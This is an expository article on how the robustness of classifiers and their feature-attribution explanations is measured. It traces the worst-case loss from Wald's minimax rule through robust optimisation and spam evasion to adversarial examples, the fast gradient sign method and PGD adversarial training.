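# Worst-case and average-case robustness of classifiers and their explanations

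## What a robustness criterion measures

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. The input is a row of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the label might be the name of the animal in it. A classifier's robustness is the extent to which its predictions stay correct when the input changes slightly, whether because of sensor noise or an attacker. Researchers measure robustness in several ways, and the same classifier can score near the top of the scale on one measure and near the bottom on another.

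*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, includes an image classifier trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier labelled 94.85% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 0% under AutoAttack, a suite of programs that search for changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. When the researchers instead shifted every pixel at random by at most 0.03, images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the noise kept their correct label 97.64% of the time.

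### Losses, perturbations and adversarial examples

A loss function measures how bad a prediction is, given the true label. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Neural networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the true label. A probability of 0.905 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.0067 gives a loss of about 5. Ordinary training aims to minimize the classifier's mean loss over the training examples.

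A robustness criterion measures the loss on x + δ instead of on x, where x is the original input and δ is a small perturbation. The perturbation set contains every δ that the criterion allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat this set as a formal statement of the attacker's power, and they want it to capture which images look alike.

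In practice the set is usually a norm ball, which contains all perturbations whose size is at most some radius ε. A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. Two common norms are the max norm, which is the largest single change, and the Euclidean norm, which is the ordinary length, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivates the max norm by the precision of digital images. Many image files store 8 bits per pixel and so discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. If every element of δ is smaller than that, the classifier's output should not change.

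The two norms allow quite different changes. Take an image of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives a perturbation of max norm 0.1 and Euclidean length 2.8. Turning seven pixels from black to white and leaving the rest unchanged also stays within a Euclidean ball of radius 2.8, but it falls outside the max-norm ball of radius 0.1. A claim that a classifier is robust is therefore incomplete unless it names both the norm and the radius. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, makes both part of the specification of robustness and concedes that neither norm models human perception perfectly.

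An adversarial example is an input x + δ, with δ in the perturbation set, that the classifier gets wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest Euclidean change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found hardly perceptible changes that made AlexNet, an image classifier, label a series of different photographs "ostrich". Their search minimizes the size of the change instead of fixing a radius in advance, as the norm-ball definition does, but it yields the same information. If the smallest change that causes an error has length 0.3, a ball of radius 0.2 contains no adversarial example and a ball of radius 0.4 contains at least one.

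Random changes do far less harm than adversarial changes of similar size. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The average distortion was 0.058 per pixel, and the network got every example wrong. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate.

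Goodfellow and colleagues explain the gap with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels. If there are n weights, each of magnitude m, an attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. If the signs of the shifts are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the change has mean zero and a typical size of about εm√n. With 784 pixels, the attacker's change is 28 times the typical random one, although both perturbations have the same max norm and the same Euclidean length.

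### Explanations as lists of scores

Robustness can also be a property of the explanation that accompanies a prediction. A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature, for instance each pixel, a score for its importance to one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey dozens of methods for computing such scores. Five of them come up most often in work on robustness:

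- Input gradients are the derivatives of the classifier's score for a label with respect to each feature.
- Integrated Gradients averages those derivatives along the straight line from a reference input, often all zeros, to the actual input, and multiplies each average by the feature's distance from its reference value.
- SmoothGrad averages the input gradients of many noisy copies of the input.
- LIME masks or alters features at random, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near the input, and uses the coefficients as scores.
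- SHAP gives each feature its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory: the average change in the output when the feature joins the others in a random order.

Sarpong and Commey's running example, f = x₁x₂, shows how an attribution changes when the input is perturbed. At the input (1, 1), the gradient is (1, 1), and Integrated Gradients with reference (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5). If the first feature rises to 1.1, the gradient becomes (1, 1.1), a change of Euclidean length 0.1, while Integrated Gradients gives (0.55, 0.55), a change of about 0.07. Two methods can therefore differ in stability on the same function and the same perturbation. Integrated Gradients also depends on the reference. With (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), it gives (0, 1) at the original input.

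A stability criterion compares the explanation at x + δ with the explanation at x, because there is no "true" attribution to use as a reference in the way a true label is used for predictions. A method that returned the same scores for every input would therefore pass perfectly while explaining nothing. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, constructed pairs of images that look identical to a person and receive the same predicted label, yet have very different attributions.

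### Three choices

A robustness criterion fixes a quantity to measure, the perturbations that count, and a way to summarise the results over those perturbations.

A robustness criterion measures the loss for a classifier and a distance between two sets of scores for an explanation. This distance can be chosen in several ways. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the mathematical properties that researchers ask of explanations, lists the Euclidean distance as well as measures that depend only on the ranking of the features, such as the overlap between the k highest-scoring features before and after the change.

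Taking a maximum over perturbations requires only a set of them, while a mean or a probability also requires a distribution, which states how likely each perturbation is. The choice of distribution affects the result. When Zhang and colleagues raised the noise level to 0.1, their ordinarily trained classifier kept its correct predictions 61.65% of the time under uniform noise but only 44.2% under Gaussian noise. Criteria for explanations often admit only perturbations that leave the predicted label unchanged. Without this restriction, a large change in the explanation might just accurately reflect a change in the prediction.

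Four summaries are in common use:

- The maximum of the loss over the perturbation set is the worst-case loss, which adversarial training tries to minimise. The corresponding maximum for an explanation is its max-sensitivity.
- The mean under a stated distribution gives average-case robustness for a classifier and average sensitivity for an explanation.
- A tail mean, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only over the worst stated fraction of perturbations, say the worst 1%.
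- The probability of failure is the share of perturbations, weighted by their likelihood, that cross some line. For a classifier the line is a wrong label, and probabilistic robustness is one minus this probability. For an explanation somebody has to choose how much change counts as failure.

How a researcher can estimate robustness also depends on whether the criterion takes a mean or a maximum over perturbations. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the mean. Estimating the maximum requires a search, and the worst perturbation it finds gives only a lower bound on the true maximum. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely hits.

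### A thousand perturbations of one input

Suppose the perturbation set around an input contains 1,000 equally likely perturbations. The cross-entropy loss is 0.1 for 999 of them and 5 for the other one. With ten possible labels, a loss of 0.1 means a correct prediction and a loss of 5 means a wrong one.

The maximum loss is 5. The mean loss is (999 × 0.1 + 5) / 1,000 = 0.1049, barely above the loss of 0.1 on each harmless perturbation. The failure probability is 0.1%. The mean loss over the worst 1%, which is ten perturbations, is (5 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.59.

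| Losses over the 1,000 perturbations | Maximum | Mean | Mean of worst 1% | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 at 0.1, one at 5 | 5 | 0.105 | 0.59 | 0.1% |
| 999 at 0.1, one at 50 | 50 | 0.150 | 5.09 | 0.1% |
| 700 at 0.1, 300 at 5 | 5 | 1.57 | 5 | 30% |

The failure probability does not depend on how severe an error is, so it stays the same if the single error becomes ten times as severe. The maximum depends only on the severity of the worst error, so making the error 300 times as common does not change it.

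The failure probability and the mean are the relevant figures for someone who faces random noise. The failure probability is usually easier to act on, since a cross-entropy loss of 50 and one of 5 both amount to a single wrong label. But even a failure rate of 0.1% can be too high if the classifier runs often, because the chance of at least one error over 1,000 independent draws is about 63%. The maximum of 5 matters little to this user. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) similarly criticizes earlier work for concentrating on adversarial perturbations without asking whether real-world processes were likely to produce them.

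For someone who faces an attacker, the maximum is the relevant figure, because an attacker who can search the set will choose the one bad perturbation every time, however rare it is. But an attacker who can only submit random guesses needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find it. Limiting the number of attempts would help against that attacker, but not against one who can compute the bad perturbation in advance.

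### From one input to a whole test set

So far the summary has concerned perturbations of a single input. A score for the classifier as a whole needs a second summary, over inputs, and this one is nearly always a mean, even when the first is a maximum. The objective of Mądry and colleagues reads

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in the perturbation set of L(x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss, y is the true label and E is the expectation over the data. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set out the alternatives in the same form. Replace the inner maximum with an expectation over random δ and the result is the average-case objective; leave δ out altogether and it is ordinary training. The outer expectation stays put throughout. A "worst-case accuracy" of 46% therefore means that 46% of test inputs survive the worst perturbation the evaluators could find, and the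 other 54% do not.

Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, use the radius of robustness of an input, which is the largest radius within which no perturbation causes an error. They call the mean of these radii over a data set "mean-case robustness" and the minimum "worst-case robustness". These names can mislead, because both measures are worst-case with respect to perturbations and differ only in how they summarize over inputs. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) likewise defines adversarial robustness as the average over inputs of the smallest change that flips the label.

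Which classifier looks more robust can depend on how results are summarized over perturbations and then over inputs. For example, two classifiers, A and B, might both label 100 unperturbed test inputs correctly. A errs on 1% of the perturbations of every input. B never errs on 99 of the inputs but errs on every random perturbation of the last one. Averaged over inputs, both are right with probability 99%. But B is right under every perturbation for 99 inputs, and A for none. Zhang and colleagues report two probabilistic figures, the average probability of staying correct and the share of inputs for which that probability reaches a threshold. At noise level 0.03, their ordinarily trained classifier had an average probability of 97.64%, and 89.82% of the inputs met a threshold of 99%.

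Taking the worst case over inputs as well would be consistent, but few people need it. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) argues that worst-case robustness is often clearly justified for an individual input but harder to justify for the classifier as a whole, since a perfect score would require correct predictions on all perturbations of all inputs. Giraudon and colleagues also point out that any classifier divides the input space into regions, and some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a border, so even a classifier that made no mistakes would have inputs with a robustness radius near zero. The minimum over a test set then depends largely on whether the set includes one of these inputs.

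## Where the worst-case loss came from

Statisticians judged procedures by their worst outcome decades before anyone tested an image classifier that way. Researchers in engineering optimisation and spam filtering used the criterion next. Depending on the problem, it was meant to guard against an unknown probability distribution, imprecise measurements, or a person who wanted the system to fail.

### Wald's minimax rule

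Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, gave the criterion its general form. According to MacTutor's online biography, *Abraham Wald*, he defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax decision rules in a 1939 paper. He devoted a 1945 article, *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, to the minimax rule and presented the full theory in a 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*.

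In Wald's setting, a statistician must choose an action from data whose probability distribution F is unknown, except that it belongs to some class Ω. In one of his examples, an inspector examines a sample from a lot of manufactured goods and accepts or rejects the whole lot without knowing what share of the units is defective. If F is the true distribution, the risk of a decision rule is its expected loss plus the expected cost of collecting the data. Wald's minimax rule minimises the largest risk over Ω, whereas a Bayes rule minimises the average risk, weighted by how likely each F is under a prior distribution.

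Suppose an inspector is checking a batch that is either good or bad. A lenient rule has a risk of 1 for a good batch and 9 for a bad one, and a strict rule has risks of 4 and 5. The strict rule is the minimax choice because its largest risk is 5, compared with 9 for the lenient rule. But if the inspector knows that 90% of batches are good, the lenient rule is better because its average risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, compared with 4.1 for the strict rule.

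Wald claimed only that the minimax rule seemed a reasonable solution when no prior distribution exists or the experimenter does not know it. He also showed that, under general conditions, a minimax rule is a Bayes rule for the "least favorable" prior. In the example, this is the prior under which every lot is bad. Minimizing the worst-case loss can therefore also minimize the average loss under the least favorable prior.

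Wald interpreted the problem as a zero-sum game in which one player picks the distribution F and gains exactly what the statistician loses. This opponent is a mathematical device, since the lot need not have been spoiled on purpose. Wald took the maximum over distributions, and the risk under each distribution is already an average over possible data, whereas a robustness criterion takes the maximum over changes to a single input.

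### Data known only within bounds

Robust optimisation, which took shape in the 1990s, considered the worst case over the data that enter a calculation. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, studied the least-squares problem of finding coefficients x that bring Ax as close as possible to b, where A and b contain measured data. They assumed that the data were unknown but bounded, and chose x to minimise the largest residual (the distance between Ax and b) that any data within the bounds could produce.

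The simplest case shows what this does to the answer. Suppose that only A is uncertain and that the error in A can turn x into a vector at most ρ times as long as x. The error then adds a vector of length at most ρ‖x‖ to the residual, and the worst error points this vector in the same direction as the existing residual. The largest residual is

‖Ax − b‖ + ρ‖x‖.

With ρ = 0.05 and coefficients of length 10, the uncertainty adds 0.5. Protecting against the worst data error therefore amounts to penalising large coefficients. Statisticians already used such penalties, known as Tikhonov regularisation, to stabilise their estimates. El Ghaoui and Lebret point out that the robust version also gives a rigorous way to set the strength of the penalty, based on the size of the error in the data.

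Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, treated problems with hard constraints, such as a production plan that must not exceed a factory's capacity. They required a plan to satisfy its constraints for every value of the data in a given uncertainty set. Satisfying them on average is not enough, because spare capacity in one case does not make up for an overload in another. If the coefficients of a constraint a·x ≤ b can lie anywhere within distance ρ of their nominal values a, the plan x must satisfy a·x + ρ‖x‖ ≤ b. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed that the robust problem remains computationally tractable when the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid, of which this ball is a special case.

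### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

A similar calculation gives the exact worst case for a linear classifier. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct, and the larger it is, the more the score can change before the prediction becomes wrong.

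Now let every feature change by at most ε. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …). Each term depends on only one feature, so an attacker can minimise the terms one at a time. The smallest possible value of y·wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker reaches by setting δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ). Adding up the terms gives

smallest margin = y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

With 1,000 weights of 0.01, the sum of absolute weights is 10, so a worst-case perturbation that moves each feature by at most ε = 0.1 lowers the margin by 1.0. An input with a margin of 1.5 drops to 0.5 and keeps its label, while one with a margin of 0.8 drops to −0.2 and changes label.

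The drop in margin depends on which norm bounds the perturbation δ. If the Euclidean length of δ is at most ε, the worst perturbation is parallel to the weight vector w, and the margin falls by ε times the Euclidean length of w. For the same weights and ε = 0.1, it falls by only 0.03.

The usual training losses fall as the margin grows, so the perturbation that minimises the margin also maximises the loss. For logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on cross-entropy, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−margin)), and the worst-case loss replaces the margin with the reduced margin. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this objective and compared it with L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of the sum of absolute weights to the training loss.

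Training on the worst perturbations and L1 regularisation differ most on inputs that the classifier already handles well. If a perturbation cuts the margin from 10 to 9, the logistic loss rises by less than 0.0001, whereas L1 regularisation with coefficient ε adds 1.0 whatever the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore describe the regulariser as more "worst case" than training on the worst perturbations. They found it far too pessimistic for deeper networks. On MNIST, they trained successfully with perturbations of size 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer left a network stuck at over 5% training error.

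### Regularisation as robustness

Several groups built robust classifiers in the 2000s. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008), Xu, Caramanis and Mannor place Lanckriet and colleagues' 2002 work among methods that assume random noise and require constraints on the classifier to hold with high probability. They cite Globerson and Roweis (2006) for a hostile setting in which spammers alter messages to avoid correct classification.

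Xu and colleagues' own result is about the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained on the hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of its weights. The hinge loss, max(1 − margin, 0), is zero when the margin is at least 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below that. Regularised SVMs were already known to generalise well, and the standard explanation was that the penalty limits the classifier's complexity. Xu and colleagues showed that the same penalty arises from a worst-case problem.

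Let an adversary move the training inputs x₁, …, xₘ by disturbances whose Euclidean lengths add up to at most c. Then, for every choice of weights and offset,

largest total hinge loss = total hinge loss on the original data + c‖w‖.

Training a regularised SVM is therefore the same as minimising the worst-case hinge loss without a regulariser. This result assumes that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly and that all the examples share the single budget c.

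If the data are not separable, every linear classifier gets at least one example wrong. That example is already on the sloping part of the hinge loss, so using the whole budget on it raises the loss by exactly c‖w‖. Spreading the budget over several examples cannot raise the loss further, because the slope is never steeper than 1. If the data are separable, c‖w‖ is only an upper bound on the increase.

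The separability condition matters for kernel SVMs, which first map the inputs into a feature space that is often much larger. Some popular mappings, including the Gaussian kernel's, always make the data separable, so only the upper bound applies. The disturbances are also defined in the feature space rather than the input space, but Xu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, robustness in the feature space implies robustness to changes in the input.

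The shared budget makes this adversary much weaker than the one in the usual robustness criterion, who may move every input by up to ε. With 1,000 training examples, an adversary who can move each one by c has 1,000 times the total budget. The equivalence therefore does not mean that an SVM trained with penalty c will withstand a perturbation of size c on each new input. Earlier robust classifiers gave each example its own budget, and Xu and colleagues call the results overly conservative. They cite evidence from Trafalis and Gilbert that ordinary regularised classifiers often do better than these robust classifiers when the disturbance is neutral noise.

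The paper also relates the worst-case loss to random noise. If the noise has a total size of at most c with probability 95%, then the loss under that noise is at most the worst-case loss for budget c with probability at least 95%. Someone who cares only about random noise can therefore use the worst-case loss as a cautious estimate of the noisy loss.

### Spammers and malware writers

In security, the opponent is a real person with his own aims. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Spammers had learned to defeat filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. In the model, every such change has a cost, and the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message through. If delivery is worth 20 to him, he will make changes that cost a total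 of 15, but not 25.

This differs from a worst-case loss in two respects. The spammer's costs and gains limit the changes, so the model needs no fixed radius. The game is also not zero-sum, because blocking a legitimate message hurts the filter's owner but does nothing for the spammer, who can alter only his own mail. The filter's objective is its expected utility over all mail, given the spammer's best response.

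Dalvi and colleagues decided against looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The best known general methods would take time triply exponential in the number of features, and equilibrium strategies assume that the opponent plays optimally, which they thought highly unrealistic. Instead, they gave each player one move. The spammer responds optimally to a filter trained on unaltered mail, and the filter then adapts to that response. Even this requires both players to know each other's costs and the filter's model. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic.

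*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) uses the distance limit that is now standard. Biggio and colleagues considered realistic constraints too complex for the existing game models, so they chose to measure how existing classifiers perform as an attacker gains knowledge and freedom. Their attacker starts with a malicious sample x⁰, such as an infected PDF file, and looks for an x that makes the classifier's score for "malicious" as low as possible, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max. A sample that barely crossed the classifier's threshold would also evade it, but the defender could catch that sample by adjusting the threshold slightly.

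Each step of the attack moves the sample against the gradient of the classifier's score. If the sample leaves the permitted region, the attack moves it back to the region's edge before the next step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), later a standard attack on neural networks, alternates the same two operations. Biggio and colleagues added an optional term that pulls the sample towards regions with many legitimate examples, because a classifier's scores are unreliable where training data is sparse. An attacker without access to the classifier can train a substitute on similar data, preferably labelled by the target classifier, and attack the substitute.

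The distance d represents the attacker's effort. For spam, it might be the number of words changed. With PDF malware, the attacker is also limited in the kind of change they can make, because they can add content to a file but cannot feasibly remove it. The changes don't have to be invisible in this setup.

### Adversarial examples in neural networks

Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon in computer vision. They expected an accurate network to be robust because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Many learning methods similarly assume that inputs very close to a training example share its label. Their search found counterexamples for every network and every sample they tried.

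The adversarial examples also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in two and trained a network of the same design on each half. They made adversarial examples for the first network and enlarged the perturbations to an average of 0.1 per pixel. The second network, which shared none of the first network's training images, mislabelled 43% of these examples. Gaussian noise of the same size caused an error rate of 2.7%. The weakness therefore extended beyond a single training run, and an attacker might exploit it without access to the target network.

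They also tried to bound the worst case from above by computing a limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers with trained weights range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 790,000. A small bound would have ruled out adversarial examples, but one this large guarantees almost nothing, and it does not prove that they exist either.

Papers credit the discovery differently. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) adds that Biggio and colleagues observed the effect independently on MNIST, and follows Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017) in tracing the field back to spam filtering. The earlier work had shown that people could evade classifiers. The vision results added that very small changes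 to an image were enough, and that even networks with excellent test accuracy were affected.

Szegedy and colleagues' tentative explanation was that the rare pockets containing adversarial examples might lie close to virtually every test input, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that nearly linear behavior was enough to make neural networks vulnerable. A linear classifier with many features is already vulnerable, as the calculation of its smallest margin shows, and designers make neural networks behave almost linearly so that they are easier to train.

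Their fast gradient sign method applies the linear calculation to a network. Near an input x, the loss L satisfies approximately

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient now plays the part of the weights, except that the attacker wants to increase the loss instead of reducing the margin. Each feature should therefore move by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

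δ = ε·sign(g).

The predicted increase in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. Computing g takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to compute gradients for the weights. Szegedy and colleagues' method had required a computationally intensive search for every image.

The method finds the true worst perturbation for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens in MNIST, and perturbations of size 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deeper network, the method only estimates the worst perturbation, but the estimate was usually enough to cause a mistake. A maxout network, a type of neural network built from linear pieces, mislabelled 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A convolutional maxout network had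 an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of size 0.1.

Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, so the paper counted the linear pieces along lines that start at an input. The original inputs and their adversarial counterparts lay on different pieces, and lines in the fast gradient direction crossed more pieces than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption.

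The count is strong evidence against exact linearity, but the network's output can still be nearly linear along a line that crosses many pieces if their slopes hardly differ. The attack's success also does not depend on the explanation, since a perturbation that causes an error is an adversarial example however the attacker found it. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because a network can resist the fast gradient sign method where the linear approximation is poor and still be fooled by a more thorough search.

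### Two reasons for the same maximum

Researchers may maximise the loss over a norm ball to defend against an attacker or to make predictions consistent. Xu and colleagues gave both reasons in 2008. They wanted vision systems to give a consistent answer when an image changes slightly, and spam filters to withstand senders who manipulate their messages. Later work often merges the two reasons. *When Not to Classify* (2017), for instance, describes an evasion attack as a change that people cannot perceive and that makes the classifier disagree with "a consensus human decision".

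When the goal is defence, the perturbation set should contain every change the attacker can make. A spammer can add fifty visible words as long as the email still sells his product, so a limit based on human perception would leave out many useful attacks. The set might also exclude invisible changes that the attacker cannot make. If the attacker wants something other than the largest possible loss, as in Dalvi and colleagues' game, the maximum loss is still an upper bound on the damage, but it may be much larger than the actual damage.

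The worst-case loss can also be justified by consistency, without assuming an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond differently to two images when the difference between them is too small for 8-bit precision to record. They also took adversarial examples as a sign that networks with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts behind the labels. On this view, the loss is maximized to look for counterexamples. If a classifier is supposed to give the same label to all images that look alike to a person, a single counterexample shows that it doesn't, however rare it is. Rarity still matters for estimating how many mistakes the classifier will make in use.

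The motives also lead to different radii. The 8-bit argument covers changes smaller than 1/255, or about 0.004, while the MNIST experiments used 0.25, about 64 times as much. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the larger value by arguing that people can still read the digits easily. Readability is a weaker condition than invisibility, and it has to be checked for each data set.

The vision results nevertheless made worst-case loss the usual standard for robustness. Ordinary testing had not revealed the problem, since one of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues fooled on every image had a test error of only 1.64%. Adversarial examples made for one network could also fool others, which made the problem look like a practical threat as well as a scientific puzzle. The fast gradient sign method let researchers measure it on a whole test set with little computation. The norm ball also helped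 establish the standard, because researchers interested in either the threat or the puzzle could report the error rate at a given ε and compare their results.

Mądry and colleagues then made the worst-case loss the explicit objective of training. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) applies the same formula to explanations. It replaces the classifier with a simple linear explanation and the true label with the output of the model being explained, then trains the explanation against the worst perturbation of each input.

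## Adversarial training as minimisation of the worst-case loss

Adversarial training fits a classifier to perturbed copies of its training inputs, with each perturbation chosen to make the loss as large as possible. The trainer takes the expected worst-case loss of Mądry and colleagues and minimises it over the network's weights θ:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation over the perturbation set S is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under the strongest attack. Earlier methods fit the same scheme. For instance, training on examples from the fast gradient sign method solves the inner problem with a single linear approximation.

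The objective is attractive because it covers every perturbation in the set S, including those that only future attack methods would find. If an input's worst-case cross-entropy loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the classifier gives the true label a probability above 50% under every perturbation in S, so its prediction is correct for all of them.

Training against one attack gives no such assurance. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on fast gradient sign perturbations of CIFAR-10 images. It correctly labelled 95.1% of the test images under that attack but 0% under projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several smaller steps. The network had overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that the one-step attack produces.

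### One training step

No known method computes the inner maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the attack climbs.) For CIFAR-10 they measured brightness from 0 to 255, let each colour value change by up to ε = 8, and took seven steps of size α = 2. One training step on a small batch of images goes as follows:

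1. Pick a random starting perturbation δ inside the perturbation set for each image.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbed image.
3. Add α·sign(g) to δ, so that every colour value moves by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project δ back onto the perturbation set by resetting any change above 8 to 8 and any change below −8 to −8.
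5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken seven steps.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at x + δ, using the original label, and move the weights a short way against it.

If a colour value is 100, its random starting change is −3, and the gradient is positive at every step, the first five steps take the change to −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. The sixth would take it to 9, so the projection resets it to 8, where it stays at the seventh. The network then trains on a value of 108. The search starts from a different random point each time the same image comes up, which is why Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running several searches per training step.

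A gradient-based search can get stuck at a local maximum, a perturbation with a higher loss than its neighbours but not the highest in the set. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The searches ended at many widely separated perturbations, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much larger losses than PGD, but acknowledged that there could be isolated, much higher maxima that such attacks would rarely find.

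### Danskin's theorem

The worst perturbation δ depends on the weights, but step 6 treats it as a constant. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives conditions under which this is correct.

Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss of one input. Suppose that the perturbation set is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights exists everywhere and varies continuously. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum at the current weights, then

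gradient of φ(θ) = gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with respect to θ, with δ* held fixed.

The trainer can therefore find the worst perturbation, forget how it was found, and take an ordinary training step on the perturbed input.

Adversarial training does not meet these conditions exactly. Many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero where no gradient exists. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless in practice because training almost never lands exactly on a kink.

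PGD also finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the theorem applies to an attacker confined to that region. The weight update then reduces the loss at the perturbation PGD found, but the full set may still contain a worse perturbation. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading when the inner solution is far from optimal.

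Even an exact solution of the inner problem can mislead if several perturbations tie for the maximum. Suppose two perturbations both give a loss of 1 at the current weights. If u and v are small changes to two of the weights, let the losses become

1 + u + 2v for the first perturbation and 1 + u − 2v for the second.

A trainer who finds only the first perturbation computes the gradient (1, 2) and moves against it, to u = −t and v = −2t for some small positive t. The first loss falls to 1 − 5t, but the second rises to 1 + 3t, so the worst-case loss increases. A smaller learning rate reduces this increase but does not prevent it. Decreasing u alone would have lowered both losses.

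Mądry and colleagues claimed in a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved it with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The original proof shows only that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient. A function with a kink can rise in one direction without falling in the opposite one, and the worst-case loss in the example above rises in both.

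Latorre and colleagues proposed an alternative that combines the gradients from several adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster than the PGD baseline early in training and was more stable. PGD training still performed better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply, and justifies the method by its results in practice.

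### Bounds from attacks and from certificates

Testing a classifier with attacks tends to overestimate its robustness. PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the share of inputs classified correctly under PGD is an upper bound on the share that would be classified correctly under every perturbation in the set. A more thorough search tightens this bound. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network classified 93.2% of test digits correctly against 40 PGD steps from one starting point, and 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

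Other defences lost far more accuracy when researchers attacked them properly. In late 2020, RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, listed four published defences with accuracies between 89% and 94% on unperturbed images but below 1.5% under AutoAttack. Some defences only make gradients useless to the attacker and leave the adversarial examples in place, so AutoAttack combines improved versions of PGD with an attack that uses no gradients.

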